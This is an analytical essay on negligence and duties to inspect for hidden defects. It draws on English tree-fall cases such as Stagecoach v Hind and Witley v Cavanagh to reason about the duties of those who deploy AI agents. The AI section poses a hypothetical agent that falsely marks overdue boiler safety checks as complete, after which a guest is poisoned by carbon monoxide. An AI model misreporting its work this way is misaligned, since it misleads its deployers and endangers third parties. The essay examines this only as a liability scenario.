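# Reasonable inspection duties for deployers of autonomous AI systems that can harm third parties

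## Negligence, hidden defects and who runs an AI agent

Negligence is the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. In most cases the defendant did something careless, such as driving too fast, but in others the defendant failed to find something. The classic example is a tree beside a road. A limb tore away near the foot of the trunk, and the bare wood began to rot. The rot spread inward, out of sight, while the tree still grew a full crown of leaves every spring. Decades later, on a windy night, the trunk fell on a passing car and injured the driver. The owner did not know anything was wrong. The question is whether a sensible owner would have glanced at the tree now and then, paid an expert to examine it, or done nothing.

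In *Stagecoach South Western Trains Ltd v Hind & Anor*, the English High Court judge Coulson (2014) described an ash in Staines, west of London, that decayed in much this way before one of its stems fell in front of a train. Courts have been deciding tree cases since at least the 1920s. Companies that let AI systems act on their own now face a similar question about how hard they must look for an unnoticed fault before it hurts a stranger. Courts have said much less about this, so most of the answer has to come by analogy, and a court's rule about trees applies only to trees until a court extends it.

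### The four parts of a claim

To win, the driver must prove four things: duty, breach, causation and damage. Lawyers divide this list in slightly different ways, but the differences hardly matter in the case of the tree. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the law professor Choi (2024) splits causation in two for American law. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, adds that under English law the loss must have been sufficiently foreseeable. It summarises a 2026 legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice.

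To establish duty, the driver must show that the law requires the owner to take some care to avoid harming her. American courts now define this duty broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and Choi notes that defendants seldom contest it. English courts expect the owner of a roadside tree to act as a reasonable and prudent landowner would. The driver can therefore easily establish duty, even though she and the owner have never met.

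Breach means falling short of the care owed. Courts judge this objectively, by what a reasonable person in the owner's position would have done, so an owner who honestly tried their best can still be in breach. Choi explains that under this standard, people who build AI models cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, and following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry is lax. But they are not required to use cutting-edge research that few practitioners have taken up. In the tree case, nearly all the argument is about breach, because the parties will disagree about how closely a prudent owner would have looked.

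The carelessness must also have caused the injury. An owner who never looked at the tree may well have been careless, but the claim fails if a look would have shown only green leaves and sound bark. In *Micklewright v Surrey County Council* (2011), a similar case about a death from a falling branch, the trial judge found that even a proper system of inspection would not have revealed the decay inside, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision for the council. Courts also refuse claims where the link between conduct and harm is too remote. Bad weather will not usually break the link, since a rotten tree falling in the wind is the danger at issue. At Staines, snow and gale-force wind explained why the stem fell that night, but both sides accepted that the weather was not the main cause.

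Damage is the easiest element for the driver to prove, given the broken bones and crushed car. If the trunk had fallen across an empty road, the owner would have been just as careless, but nobody would have had a claim. Courts are also wary of compensating purely financial loss, so a salesman who missed a deal because he sat for two hours behind the fallen tree would probably recover nothing. This limit matters more for software than for trees because much of the harm an AI system can do is financial. American courts have made some exceptions, and Choi points to data breach cases as a notable one.

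### What the owner knew, and what the owner should have known

If a neighbour had told the owner that the trunk sounded hollow, the owner would have had actual notice, meaning knowledge of the danger. The dispute would then mostly be about whether the owner felled the tree, called someone in or ignored the warning, rather than about inspection.

An owner has constructive notice of a danger if they did not know of it but would have discovered it by taking reasonable care. The law treats this owner much as if they had known. A duty to inspect therefore matters only when the owner lacks actual knowledge, and a dispute over how much inspection was due is essentially a dispute over constructive notice. The rot in the example is a latent defect, a dangerous condition that ordinary observation does not reveal. The owner has constructive notice of it only if reasonable care required more than ordinary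 observation.

The leading English authority is *Caminer v Northern Investment Trust*, a House of Lords decision reported in 1951 about a fallen elm. Lord Reid said that the owners' duty was "not limited" to dangers they knew about, and that the first step was to look at the trees near the road or get someone else to. Without such a rule, owners would have an incentive not to look. The owners still won, because the elm appeared healthy and the evidence did not show that an expert would have found it dangerous.

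The Occupiers' Liability Act 1984 uses a similar, though perhaps narrower, idea. As the Court of Appeal quoted it in *The White Lion Hotel v James* (2021), the Act protects people other than invited visitors where the occupier "is aware of the danger or has reasonable grounds to believe that it exists". An occupier who has never looked may have no such grounds. On that reading, the Act requires less of that occupier than Lord Reid required of an owner with trees beside a highway.

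Some defects cannot be found by reasonable inspection. In *Noble v Harrison* (1926), a limb fell on a passer-by because of a flaw that inspection could not have revealed. The court refused to make the owner "an insurer of nature", so the injured person bore the loss. Under strict liability, which does not require proof that the defendant was careless, the owner would have paid whether or not an inspection could have found the flaw.

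### How much care is enough

The best-known attempt to define "reasonable" came from an American case about a barge that sank. In January 1944, the *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with other barges outside it. Men from a tug readjusted its lines while working to free another barge. The barges then broke adrift, and a tanker's propeller made a hole near the bottom of the *Anna C*. Tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak, so it sank with its cargo of flour.

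Was the barge's owner careless to leave her unattended? Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, said that no general rule could settle it and named three things that the answer depends on: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Liability depends on whether

B < P × L

so the law requires a precaution when it costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If an inspection costs £100 and would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a £500,000 injury, P × L is £500 and the owner should pay for it. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, P × L falls to £50 and the owner need not.

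The word "remove" matters because an inspector who misses nine hidden defects in ten prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. In the first example that is £50, so the inspection is no longer worth its £100 cost. This calculation goes further than the opinion, which gave no figures. Hand reasoned from the circumstances. The harbour was crowded, the January days were short, and in the rush of wartime traffic someone was likely to handle the lines badly. He also accepted that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and that the bargee had to go ashore at times. The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, unless the man had an excuse for being away. The formula therefore comes from a case about no one being aboard to notice a problem in time to fix it.

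English courts weigh much the same factors without a formula. In *Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council*, where a young man broke his neck diving into a shallow lake, Lord Hoffmann listed the likelihood of injury, its seriousness, the cost of prevention and the social value of the activity that creates the risk. Hand's formula has no separate term for social value. The judgment in *The White Lion Hotel v James* describes how this balancing worked in *Cook v Swansea City Council* (2017), where a woman slipped on ice in an unstaffed council car park that the council gritted only when somebody reported a danger. The Court of Appeal found no breach because gritting every such car park in cold weather would have been costly and out of proportion to the risk, it would have drawn staff from more urgent places, and the likely alternative was to close the car parks whenever it froze.

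These cases apply less readily to hidden defects. The lake and the ice were obvious dangers, and the courts relied heavily on people's ability to look out for themselves. A driver passing a rotten tree can't do that, so one of the main reasons for not holding the defendant liable is absent.

The burden of precaution (B) and the probability of harm (P) are hard to estimate for AI. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool because it picks up patterns no doctor can see. A doctor can't check the tool's output, so B has no sensible value. P is also uncertain while companies keep their records of failures private. Htin fears that courts will then treat the harm itself as proof that somebody skipped a precaution. To prevent this, Htin proposes defining B through concrete steps, such as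 training staff for failures, and collecting incident reports so that P can be measured. The objection about the doctor seems strongest where the only available check is for a person to repeat the machine's work, and many checks are less burdensome than that.

### Who runs an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software or machines, with little or no human approval of each step. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of an agent told to arrange a holiday. The agent splits the job into steps, searches for somewhere to stay, and books the flights and rooms itself.

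In a hypothetical case, a company that manages rented flats buys access to an AI company's model and connects the model to its email and maintenance records. The resulting agent reads complaints, writes to contractors, books visits and marks jobs as finished. Employees do not approve each message or change to a record. After some months, the agent starts marking overdue boiler checks as complete, which clears the backlog. One of those boilers is faulty, and a tenant's weekend guest breathes in carbon monoxide.

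The AI company is the developer, the person or company that builds or trains the system. The property manager is the deployer, which puts the system to use and decides what it may do. The weekend guest, like the driver passing the tree, is a third party, someone harmed who neither runs the system nor has a contract about it. Real supply chains can be longer. The Law Commission notes that a few organisations develop the largest models, while many others train them further or build them into their own products. One company can also be both developer and deployer. Waymo, for example, develops driverless cars and runs them as a taxi service.

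The agent cannot be a defendant, because the law does not recognise it as a person, and a company is unlikely to escape liability by blaming it. Choi finds it unconvincing to argue that an AI model is an independent actor whose conduct breaks the chain of causation, since a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible for doing so. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the taskforce's statement, said that in the real world there is a user, "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose", the Law Gazette reported.

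That decision puts the deployer in a position similar to the landowner's. The property manager chose to use the agent, set limits on what it could do, and can switch it off. If a contractor had written that nobody ever booked the boiler visits, the manager would have had actual notice. Without such a warning, the guest would have to argue that the manager had constructive notice, perhaps because comparing a few closed jobs with contractors' invoices would have exposed the false entries.

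### Why trees, and where the comparison may fail

The boiler records looked in order, just as the tree looked healthy in full leaf. Fires and car crashes are obvious when they happen, but rot in a tree or a bad habit in an agent can go unnoticed for months and get worse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of how the European Union's AI Act handles such systems, observes that many of their risks appear only in the particular setting where someone deploys them, and then keep changing. The person at risk from a tree or an agent is a stranger who cannot inspect it. Trees and agents are also both worth keeping. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which Coulson cites, weighs the value of trees against the "limited" risk they pose. A rule strict enough to make every owner fell every roadside tree would be a bad one, and a deployer can make a similar argument about a useful agent.

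According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects English courts to extend existing law to AI step by step, by analogy. This is a forecast by lawyers that does not bind the courts, and it does not single out trees as the right analogy.

The tree cases may not fit AI agents well. Courts have refused to make owners insurers of nature partly because trees rot naturally, whereas a deployer starts its agent on purpose and for its own benefit. An agent's behaviour can also change overnight with a software update, while wood takes years to decay. Unlike a tree, an agent can leave a written record of what it did, and reading a sample of that record may be a very small burden. Lord Reid could ask what a careful owner with "a countryman's general knowledge" would have thought necessary because landowners had looked after trees for centuries. People who run AI agents have no comparable experience, and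 Choi observes that even for ordinary software, long-standing efforts to define reasonable practice have not produced agreement.

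## Whether to look, and when to call an expert: Stagecoach v Hind (2014)

Kathleen Hind, a primary school headmistress, bought a house beside the railway in Staines in 2001. An ash about 150 years old stood in an overgrown corner of the garden, right by the railway fence. One of its three stems had fallen many years before she arrived, and the other two were 16 to 18 metres tall. On 18 December 2009, one of these fell across the tracks, and an empty train hit it at about 40 miles an hour. Nobody was hurt. The train company sued Hind for repairs and other costs, which the parties agreed at £325,000. It also sued Andrew Steel, a tree surgeon who had worked in the garden.

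The stem failed for two reasons. The lost third stem had left a wound at the base of the trunk, about a metre high and 60 centimetres across, and decay had spread inward from it. The two remaining stems also met in a fork that arboriculturists (tree specialists) call an included bark union. Most forks grow stronger each year, but in this one the bark of each stem pushed against the other, and a crack opened between them.

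Ivy, brambles and nettles hid both defects. The company relied on photographs from the morning after the accident, which showed little ivy around the wound, but Coulson found that the falling stem and the clearance work had torn the ivy away. The rest of the tree looked healthy. A photograph taken about three months before the accident showed a dense crown with good colour, and the growth rings showed a decade of steady growth.

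### Why the owner did not have to call an expert

The company argued that because the ash stood beside a railway, Hind should have paid an arboriculturist to inspect it regularly, whether or not anything looked wrong. Its barrister accepted that no court had clearly placed such a duty on an ordinary landowner. The company's expert had first written that more detailed inspections became necessary only "if the tree displays unusual characteristics", then dropped those words from his second report. He said this was to save space, but Coulson called that explanation absurd and found that the expert had cut the passage because it damaged the company's case.

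Coulson rejected the argument. He thought a duty to hire an expert without any warning sign would come far too close to making Hind an insurer of nature. But she had to look at her trees regularly herself, particularly those near a railway, a road or a neighbour's property. An owner would have to hire someone if they were away for long periods, physically unable to look, or so ignorant of trees that looking would be pointless. Hind was a keen gardener who knew to check for fungus, growths on the bark, broken boughs and too much dead wood. She had also spent more than £4,000 on tree surgeons between 2001 and 2009.

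The company then argued that she had inspected the tree badly because she judged it by its leaves and ignored its structure. Coulson disagreed and found no breach of duty. She had looked at the trunk as part of the whole tree and could see nothing wrong, and even the company's expert did not expect an ordinary owner to know about included bark unions. She did not have to struggle through nettles and brambles to the foot of an apparently healthy tree and strip off the ivy to find the wound.

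### The tree surgeon

In January 2006, Hind hired Steel for £725 of work that included clearing dead wood from the ash's crown. Steel climbed only the western stem because the eastern one, which later fell, overhung live rails. Stagecoach argued that he should also have considered whether the tree was safe, or at least warned somebody about its defects.

Coulson rejected this. Nobody had asked Steel to inspect the tree, so he only had to do the agreed work properly and without creating a danger. He had no control over the safety of the trains, and his connection with the company was too slight for the law to impose a wider duty. Contractors must sometimes warn their clients about obvious dangers, but Coulson said the company had this "the wrong way round", because a duty to warn starts with an obvious problem and does not oblige a contractor to look for one. Even if Steel had owed such a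 duty, there was nothing obvious to warn about. So an owner who wants a safety inspection has to ask for one, and cannot assume that a specialist hired for another job has also done an inspection.

### The cases behind the decision

Coulson built the rule from about ninety years of tree cases. In *Noble v Harrison* (1926), where a branch fell because of an undiscoverable flaw, Rowlatt J said that an owner is liable for the dangerous state of property if they caused the danger, allowed it to arise by neglecting a duty, or failed to fix it within a reasonable time after they knew or ought to have known of it. A naturally rotting tree normally comes under the third. The owner is not at fault until proper inspection would show that nature "can no longer be relied upon".

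In *Brown v Harrison* (1947), the easier case, anyone could have seen the danger, and Somervell LJ held an owner responsible for what an ordinary layman could see with his own eyes "if he chooses to use them". Three years later, in *Lambourn v London Brick Co*, a tree fell because somebody had severed its roots, which was not obvious to an observer. Finnemore J said that a prudent landowner had no duty to make "a meticulous examination" of individual trees. The two cases left open how much the person looking had to know.

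The House of Lords took up that question in *Caminer v Northern and London Investment Trust Ltd*, where an elm fell on people using a busy London road. Lord Reid decided that owners must look at trees near the highway or send someone else. He then had to say who was fit to look, since sending a person who knew nothing about trees would be useless. Lord Normand placed the necessary knowledge between that of a scientific arboriculturist and that of an "ordinary urban observer of trees". Lord Reid asked whether a careful owner, used to dealing with trees but not an expert, would think it necessary to call one in or would at first rely on their own judgment.

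He answered this partly by considering what owners did in practice. He reasoned that many people must own elms beside busy roads, so if prudence required expert advice, there should have been evidence that owners fairly often sought it. There was little such evidence, even allowing that reasonable people often neglect things they know they ought to do. He was therefore not convinced that the owners needed an expert.

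Elms caused difficulty because of their bad reputation. Lord Normand said that they resist wind less well than other common British trees, drop limbs more readily and catch more diseases, and that their roots are shallow and decay with age. He therefore thought that an owner who knew little about elms should ask an experienced landowner or a practical forester, though "not a scientific expert in the ordinary case". A species' known weakness could thus raise the level of care required before any particular tree showed a fault.

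Coulson read *Caminer* as requiring an expert inspection, mainly because the tree was an elm. That reading seems to go further than Lord Reid's own words. It mattered because *Caminer* was the train company's only possible authority for a duty to hire an expert even when a tree showed no warning signs. Coulson also distinguished the case because its defendant was a property company that could act only through agents and had far more money than Hind.

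The people injured by the elm lost, although Lord Normand considered that the owners had not done what their duty required. If they had, he said, "it would have made no difference", because the elm had none of the usual warning signs, such as disease, a crown too large for its stem or rising roots. The owners therefore won for a different reason from Hind, who won because she had looked properly.

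In *Caminer*, Lord Radcliffe questioned, but did not resolve, the common assumption that the owner of a tree beside a busy street must take more care than the owner of trees beside a country lane. He was "not certain of the logic", since a tree falls only once, and it is little comfort to someone injured in the lane that they were unlikely to be there. The economic argument for the distinction is that inspections cost money and prevent more injuries where more people pass, but this does not help the person injured in the lane.

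In *Quinn v Scott* (1965), a visibly decayed tree belonging to the National Trust, a large conservation charity, fell across a highway, and the Trust was liable. Glyn-Jones J said that a landowner with this belt of trees beside a busy road had a duty to obtain skilled advice about their safety. Read alone, that statement bases the duty on where the trees stood, whether or not they showed signs of decay. But the visible decay should have led the Trust to fell the tree even without expert advice, so the case only weakly supports a duty to have experts inspect healthy-looking trees, and the support is weaker still for ordinary householders.

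The case closest to Hind's was that of Christopher Imison, who was unloading bicycles from his car in August 2007 when an oak branch fell and killed him. *A trunk call* (Unthank, 2011) gives the branch's weight as nearly a ton. Surrey County Council was responsible for the oak and some 2 million other trees along 3,600 miles of road. According to *Root and branch discussion occupiers liability trees*, by the law firm Michelmores, central government advised the council in 1975 to inspect its trees. The council engaged someone to do so 29 years later, and he had not yet reached this oak when the branch fell.

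The trial judge held that this system was inadequate and then considered what an adequate one would have found. *Causation and tree branch claims* (Piper, 2010), by a barrister who advised the council, sets out the judge's reasoning. The law required a quick visual check by someone with a working knowledge of trees. That person might have seen some discoloured bark from the ground, but neither this alone nor the old pruning wounds would have led them to call an arboriculturist. Imison's partner, who brought the claim, could not prove that there had been a visible crack or discoloured leaves.

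In *Micklewright v Surrey County Council* (2011), the Court of Appeal asked whether a routine check would have led to an expert inspection, and whether the expert would then have had the branch removed. An expert probably would have found the decay and had the branch removed, but the claim failed because nothing would have prompted an expert inspection. An injured person therefore has to prove that a routine check would have led to an expert inspection, not only that an expert could have found the defect.

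### The five principles

Coulson drew five principles from these cases. In plain words:

1. The owner must act as a reasonable and prudent landowner would.
2. The duty must not become an unreasonable burden or make the owner an insurer of nature, but the owner must act on a danger they can see.
3. The owner should look over the trees informally and regularly.
4. The owner should sometimes arrange a fuller inspection by an arboriculturist, usually because an informal look has revealed a possible problem, but sometimes because the owner lacks the knowledge or ability to look.
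5. The owner's resources may affect how they carry out the duty.

In this staged inspection, everything gets quick, regular checks, and an expert examines something only when a sign or event makes a closer inspection necessary. Coulson called such a sign or event a "trigger". One of the experts at the trial gave sparse or dying foliage and an unusual amount of dead wood as examples.

According to the Arboricultural Association's *Witley Parish Council v Cavanagh*, the Court of Appeal, a higher court, restated these principles in 2018 when it upheld a finding that a parish council should have inspected a lime tree at least every two years.

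### Three kinds of inspection

Coulson also relied on guidance from the National Tree Safety Group, a partnership of tree owners, professional bodies and conservation organisations. *Common sense risk management of trees* (2011), the Group's summary for landowners, describes three kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | What it involves | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal observation | Noticing the trees, and changes in them, during daily life or work | An owner, gardener or employee who knows the site | Continually |
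| Formal inspection | A visit solely to check trees, by vehicle or on foot | Someone with a general knowledge of trees who can recognise serious ill health or damage | At intervals that depend on how heavily people use the area, the risk and the owner's resources |
| Detailed inspection | A close examination from the ground and, in a few cases, climbing, root and soil checks or instruments that assess decay | A specialist with relevant experience | Usually after an earlier check has raised a concern |

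Hind had to make only informal observations, while the quick visual check in Micklewright's case was closer to a formal inspection. Courts have therefore expected a more thorough first check from a highway authority than from a householder, although neither had to send a specialist to every tree. The Group makes an exception for valuable trees that owners want to keep despite a significant risk. These trees are likely to need regular detailed inspections because the owner already knows of the danger.

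The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, also recommends checking in stages. Its *Management of the risk from falling trees or branches* (2007) advises owners to divide their trees into at least two zones, according to how often people come near them. Trees in the busier zone should get periodic quick checks for obvious signs of instability, by someone who knows trees but need not be a specialist. Owners should also have a way to order extra checks after severe gales, vehicle collisions or utility works nearby. The HSE considers it "disproportionate" to inspect and record every tree in public spaces. Coulson quoted stronger wording, "grossly disproportionate".

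Neither document is law. The HSE wrote its guidance for its own inspectors and council enforcement officers, who apply criminal safety legislation. It describes the National Tree Safety Group's advice as best practice, above the legal minimum. The Group accepts that a court will decide for itself what a prudent landowner would have done. It issued a second edition in 2024, partly because of new court cases and because diseases that once caused isolated problems now affect a large share of the country's trees, according to Landscape & Amenity's *The National Tree Safety Group launches 2nd edition of Common Sense Risk* (2024). If courts follow Lord Normand's reasoning about elms, they could expect more from owners of a tree species once a disease affecting it is widely known.

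### How dangerous trees are

The case against inspecting every tree depends on how rarely trees kill people. Research by Middlesex University for the National Tree Safety Group's full guidance, *Common sense risk management of trees* (2011), found that falling or fallen trees and branches killed 64 people in the UK in the ten years from January 1999. That is roughly one death per 10 million people each year, in a population of about 60 million. The corresponding risk was 1 in 16,800 for road accidents and about 1 in 1.5 million for gas incidents. About 55 people a year went to accident and emergency departments with injuries from trees, compared with 262,000 with injuries from footballs.

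A rough calculation helps explain why staged inspection makes economic sense. The HSE, as quoted by the National Tree Safety Group, estimated that a tree in or near an area of public use has about a 1-in-10-million chance of killing someone. Suppose that chance is yearly and a specialist charges £100 a tree. Annual inspections would then cost £1 billion for each death prevented, even if specialists never missed a defect. If a glance costs 10p, the figure falls to £1 million. The prices are invented, and a glance misses more defects, but the gap is wide. When specialists are called only after a trigger, they inspect trees that are much more likely than average to fail, so each £100 reduces the risk more.

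The low death rate does not show that owners can stop looking. The researchers measured it while many owners were already checking their trees, and the Group says the risk is low partly because those owners found and dealt with hazardous trees. The risk also varies widely between places. About four of the roughly six deaths each year involved roadside trees that fell on vehicles or that vehicles ran into. The HSE warns its inspectors that a very low average risk does not settle what the law requires in an individual case, and that owners should still take reasonably practicable precautions.

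### Whether richer owners must do more

The principle about resources comes from *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967) and *Leakey v National Trust* (1980), which concerned natural hazards on land other than falling trees. An owner who did nothing to create a hazard must do what is reasonable to prevent harm from it, and what is reasonable depends partly on what the owner can afford. Coulson said only that resources "may have a relevance", in explaining why a property company might have to do more than a headmistress.

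It remains unsettled how much more a large owner must do. The law firm Michelmores cites cases in which courts seem to have assumed that a large owner would use trained inspectors. In *Poll v Viscount Asquith of Morley*, where a motorcyclist hit a fallen ash, the court chose the middle of three levels of inspector, which probably meant someone more skilled than the House of Lords had in mind in 1951. But the firm thinks that expecting even a large institution to have experts watching every bough would overstate the duty.

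A 2021 decision supports that view. In August 2016, a large branch fell from a diseased horse chestnut at Lyme Park, a National Trust estate in Cheshire, and catastrophically injured a woman sitting beneath it. *The extent of duty of care in tree maintenance*, published by the Trust's insurer, Zurich, describes the case. The Trust's inspector had walked past the tree 20 months earlier and found nothing that needed action. Both sides' experts agreed that any outward decay on the branch would have been on its upper side, out of sight from the ground. The woman's expert said that other features of the tree, including large cavities, called for an inspection from above. The judge disagreed and dismissed the claim, because a competent inspector would have seen no obvious defect and a stricter standard would make the system too slow and expensive to run.

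The Trust could afford more than Hind. It used a trained inspector and a fixed timetable, and the judge assessed that inspector against other competent inspectors. But the Trust did not have to have anyone climb a tree without a reason. The cases suggest that a larger owner has to do the first stage more formally and with more skill, but still has to do the second only when there is a reason to. Having many trees does not excuse an owner from the first stage, since the judge found Surrey's system inadequate even though the council had 2 million trees.

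### Ivy over the evidence

Hind won largely because nobody could see the wound. If the trunk had been bare, a metre of rotten wood would have been visible, and an owner who saw it and did nothing would probably have lost. The rule therefore seems to favour an owner who neglects a corner of the garden over one who tidies it. This is especially worrying when an owner suspects a problem and prefers not to find out.

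The judgment limits this effect. Coulson excused Hind from stripping ivy off a tree that otherwise looked healthy. A thin or dying crown would have shown above the ivy and called for a closer look. He also found that she was a careful owner, and she said that much of the ivy had spread from the railway's side of the fence. None of these cases involved someone who let ivy grow to hide a defect. Such an owner would probably do badly in court, since *Brown v Harrison* does not protect people who choose not to look, and a strong suspicion of decay may come close to actual notice.

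Ivy is also too common to treat as a trigger in every case. Clearing it from every tree would bring back the burden that staged inspection is meant to avoid. Piper notes that the trial judge in the Surrey case rejected the argument that extensive ivy called for an expert, either alone or together with the other signs.

Even so, Coulson's reliance on the crown is questionable. Full foliage shows that a tree is growing, but this ash had full foliage while its base rotted and its fork split. Healthy leaves tell an owner very little about a hidden trunk. The experts at the trial disagreed about what even a professional should do when vegetation hides the trunk. The company's expert wanted some basic clearance. Hind's expert said it depended on the effort and resources involved, and Steel's would have waited for signs visible from beyond the vegetation.

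The view of Hind's expert fits best with Hand's weighing of burden against risk. Clearing the lowest metre and a half of one trunk is a modest job, and a tree that could fall in front of a passenger train is a serious danger, so a professional inspector might reasonably treat a hidden trunk as reason enough for a closer inspection. Coulson did not require a householder to do the same. Clearing the trunk would probably have exposed the decay at Staines, but an ordinary owner might still have seen the fork without realising it was dangerous.

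## How often to inspect: Witley Parish Council v Cavanagh (2018)

Coulson required owners to look over their trees regularly but did not say how often. In *Cavanagh v Witley Parish Council*, the trial judge held that the owner of one tree should have inspected it at least every two years. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision in October 2018.

The tree was a mature lime on land belonging to Witley Parish Council, a small local authority in Surrey. It was between 20 and 30 metres tall and leant towards the busy A283, with a bus stop beside it and a house across the road. On 3 January 2012, after a stormy night, it fell onto a passing bus and crushed the cab. The driver, Andrew Cavanagh, spent 13 days in intensive care. The Haslemere Herald's *Council loses legal battle after bus was hit by tree* reports that he suffered a brain injury and many fractures, and lost the use of his right hand.

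Decay had spread through the lime's roots into the base of its trunk. The council had arranged surveys of its trees in 2006 and 2009, and after the 2006 survey it had the lime's dead wood removed and its crown thinned. The barrister Richard Stead, in *The Effect of the Court of Appeal Judgment in Witley Parish Council*, sets out what an inspector could have seen and when. A fungal bracket, the shelf-like growth of a wood-rotting fungus, was only beginning to form in late summer 2009, so even a thorough inspection that year would not have found it. By January 2012 it was well advanced, about 30 centimetres above the ground, with fungal growth clearly visible at the back of the tree. A competent survey on foot would have found the bracket by then, but someone driving past would have noticed nothing because the crown was full and held little dead wood.

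### Why three years was too long

The trial judge, Sir Alistair MacDuff, objected that the council had put every tree it owned on the same three-year cycle, which he called "part of the problem" (Goudie, 2017, *Roadside Trees*). Young saplings far from any road could have waited much longer, and the council could have used the time saved to inspect the few trees able to do serious damage. The judge did not say that three years was too long for trees in general, and the experts on both sides agreed that it was normally adequate even for roadside trees, according to the National Tree Safety Group.

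Suppose a council inspects 100 trees every three years, which is about 33 inspections a year. If it instead inspected the ten most dangerous trees every 18 months and the other 90 every five years, it would make about 25. It would inspect the dangerous trees twice as often with about a quarter fewer inspections overall, but it would be more likely to miss a defect in one of the other 90.

MacDuff put the lime among the trees that needed special care because it was large, heavy, close to old age and leaning towards a busy road. Under Hand's formula, its age raised the probability of failure, since older trees can become diseased and unstable fairly quickly, while its weight and position raised the gravity of the injury. He thought an 18-month cycle would also have been reasonable. Jones and Rands explain in *The dangers of one-size-fits-all tree inspection regimes* that this interval is attractive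 because the inspector sees the tree in leaf on one visit and bare on the next. A 24-month cycle always brings the inspector back in the same season.

The council had also received warnings about its timetable. The 2006 survey was stated to be good "for 24 months", but the next one came three years later. In 2009 the council asked for an individual report on the lime, which suggested that it already thought this tree needed particular care. The parish council also knew that the local borough council inspected trees in high-risk places every year, including those that looked healthy. In *Caminer*, Lord Reid had inferred from other owners' habits that a prudent owner did not need an expert. In *Witley*, the borough's practice counted against the defendant, although one borough's practice is weak evidence of what owners generally do.

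On appeal, the council argued that the lime stood in a high-risk position but was not itself a high-risk tree. Weightmans' *Cavanagh v Witley Parish Council, Court of Appeal* explains that specialists generally call a tree high-risk only when they have found it unhealthy, and nobody had found anything wrong with this one. The consultant Jeremy Barrell defends the distinction in *A legal update for arboriculturists*. He argues that risk is likelihood multiplied by consequences, so a busy bridge isn't a high-risk place unless it is also likely to collapse. He would call the roadside at Witley "high occupancy" instead.

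Barrell is right about the vocabulary, but this did not help the council. Owners learn through inspection that a tree has become more likely to fail. An owner who waits for signs of ill health before inspecting more often needs somebody to notice those signs, and there was no evidence that anyone from the council looked at the lime between 2009 and 2012. The Court of Appeal held that the tree's size, age, weight and location were enough to justify more frequent inspection. It also rejected an argument that the lean was irrelevant, because the judge could use common sense about which way a leaning tree would fall.

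This is consistent with the rule in Hind's case that an expert is needed only after a trigger, because Witley concerned the routine first check. How often that check was needed could depend on where a tree stood and what it could hit, even if nothing appeared to be wrong.

### Zones

MacDuff relied heavily on *Hazards from Trees* (Lonsdale, 2000), a Forestry Commission guide that recommends dividing land into zones according to how often people come within reach of a falling tree. In Lonsdale's example of a large wood, the remote interior may need no regular inspection. Trees beside the paths need a periodic check, perhaps at fairly long intervals. Trees along a public road may need checking more often and after severe storms, especially if the road is busy and the trees are large or old. Car parks and visitor areas have a somewhat higher priority still, because people spend longer there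 and vehicles can damage trunks and compact the soil around roots.

The guide does not prescribe a general inspection interval for roadside trees. Lonsdale says owners should inspect often enough to catch recently developed hazards. He adds that large old trees can become dangerous quite rapidly, so those on heavily used sites generally need checking about once a year.

Stead points out that the Court of Appeal seems to have misread the guide. It applied a phrase about inspecting with "especial rigour" to large trees beside main roads, whereas Lonsdale used it for car parks and amenity areas. The mistake probably did the council little harm, since the guide's advice on large old trees was stricter than the two-year interval the judge required. The lime was a borderline case, since MacDuff called it "mature on the cusp of being old".

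The judge in *Bowen (A Child) & Ors v The National Trust* had already called dividing land into risk zones a "practical and sensible approach". The inspection instructions in that case required medium-risk zones to be checked at least every two years. Witley Parish Council adopted zones after the accident.

### The claim against the tree surgeon

Cavanagh also sued David Shepherd, the tree surgeon whom the council had instructed to inspect the lime. Jones and Rands report that this claim failed because Shepherd's negligence had not caused the accident. There was no bracket to find in 2009, so a more careful inspection then would have made no difference. An inspector who overlooks a sign that is already there has a much weaker defence.

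The council could not use the same defence. Its fault was inspecting too rarely, and MacDuff found that an inspection every two years would have revealed the disease well before the accident and led the council to fell the tree or make it safe. A two-year cycle would have put an inspection in 2011 if counted from the 2009 survey, or in 2010 if counted from 2006, and the bracket was growing throughout both years.

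### Following official guidance

According to a local blog post, *Witley tree fall in 2012* (2017), the council had followed national guidelines that called for surveys every three to five years. In a negligence case, following such guidance is evidence of reasonable care, but not proof of it. Here the evidence was weak because the guidelines were general and the council had stricter advice about this particular tree. TEP's *Cavanagh v Witley Parish Council Appeal Court judgement* (2019), a note by an environmental consultancy, says that two independent specialists had recommended inspecting the lime more often than every three years. Lonsdale's guide warns owners that ignoring specialist advice they have asked for could count as negligence.

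The courts also had to choose between official documents. The HSE's guidance was less demanding than the Forestry Commission's, and MacDuff gave it little weight because it described what an owner must do "to avoid prosecution". The Court of Appeal agreed that a document about criminal liability might set a lower standard than the law of negligence. The HSE's current text gives this reading some support by stating that it is "not intended as a guide to duty holders".

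Stead, who represented Kathleen Hind in the Staines case, thinks the courts were wrong to set the HSE's guidance aside. The HSE issued it in 2007 after extensive consultation, partly to end the uncertainty that followed *Poll v Viscount Asquith of Morley*. Coulson took it into account in Hind's case, and the Court of Appeal accepted its use in *Micklewright*. Courts regularly measure employers against HSE guidance when workers sue for negligence. Stead says that after *Witley*, tree owners have to work out two standards, one for criminal law and one for civil claims.

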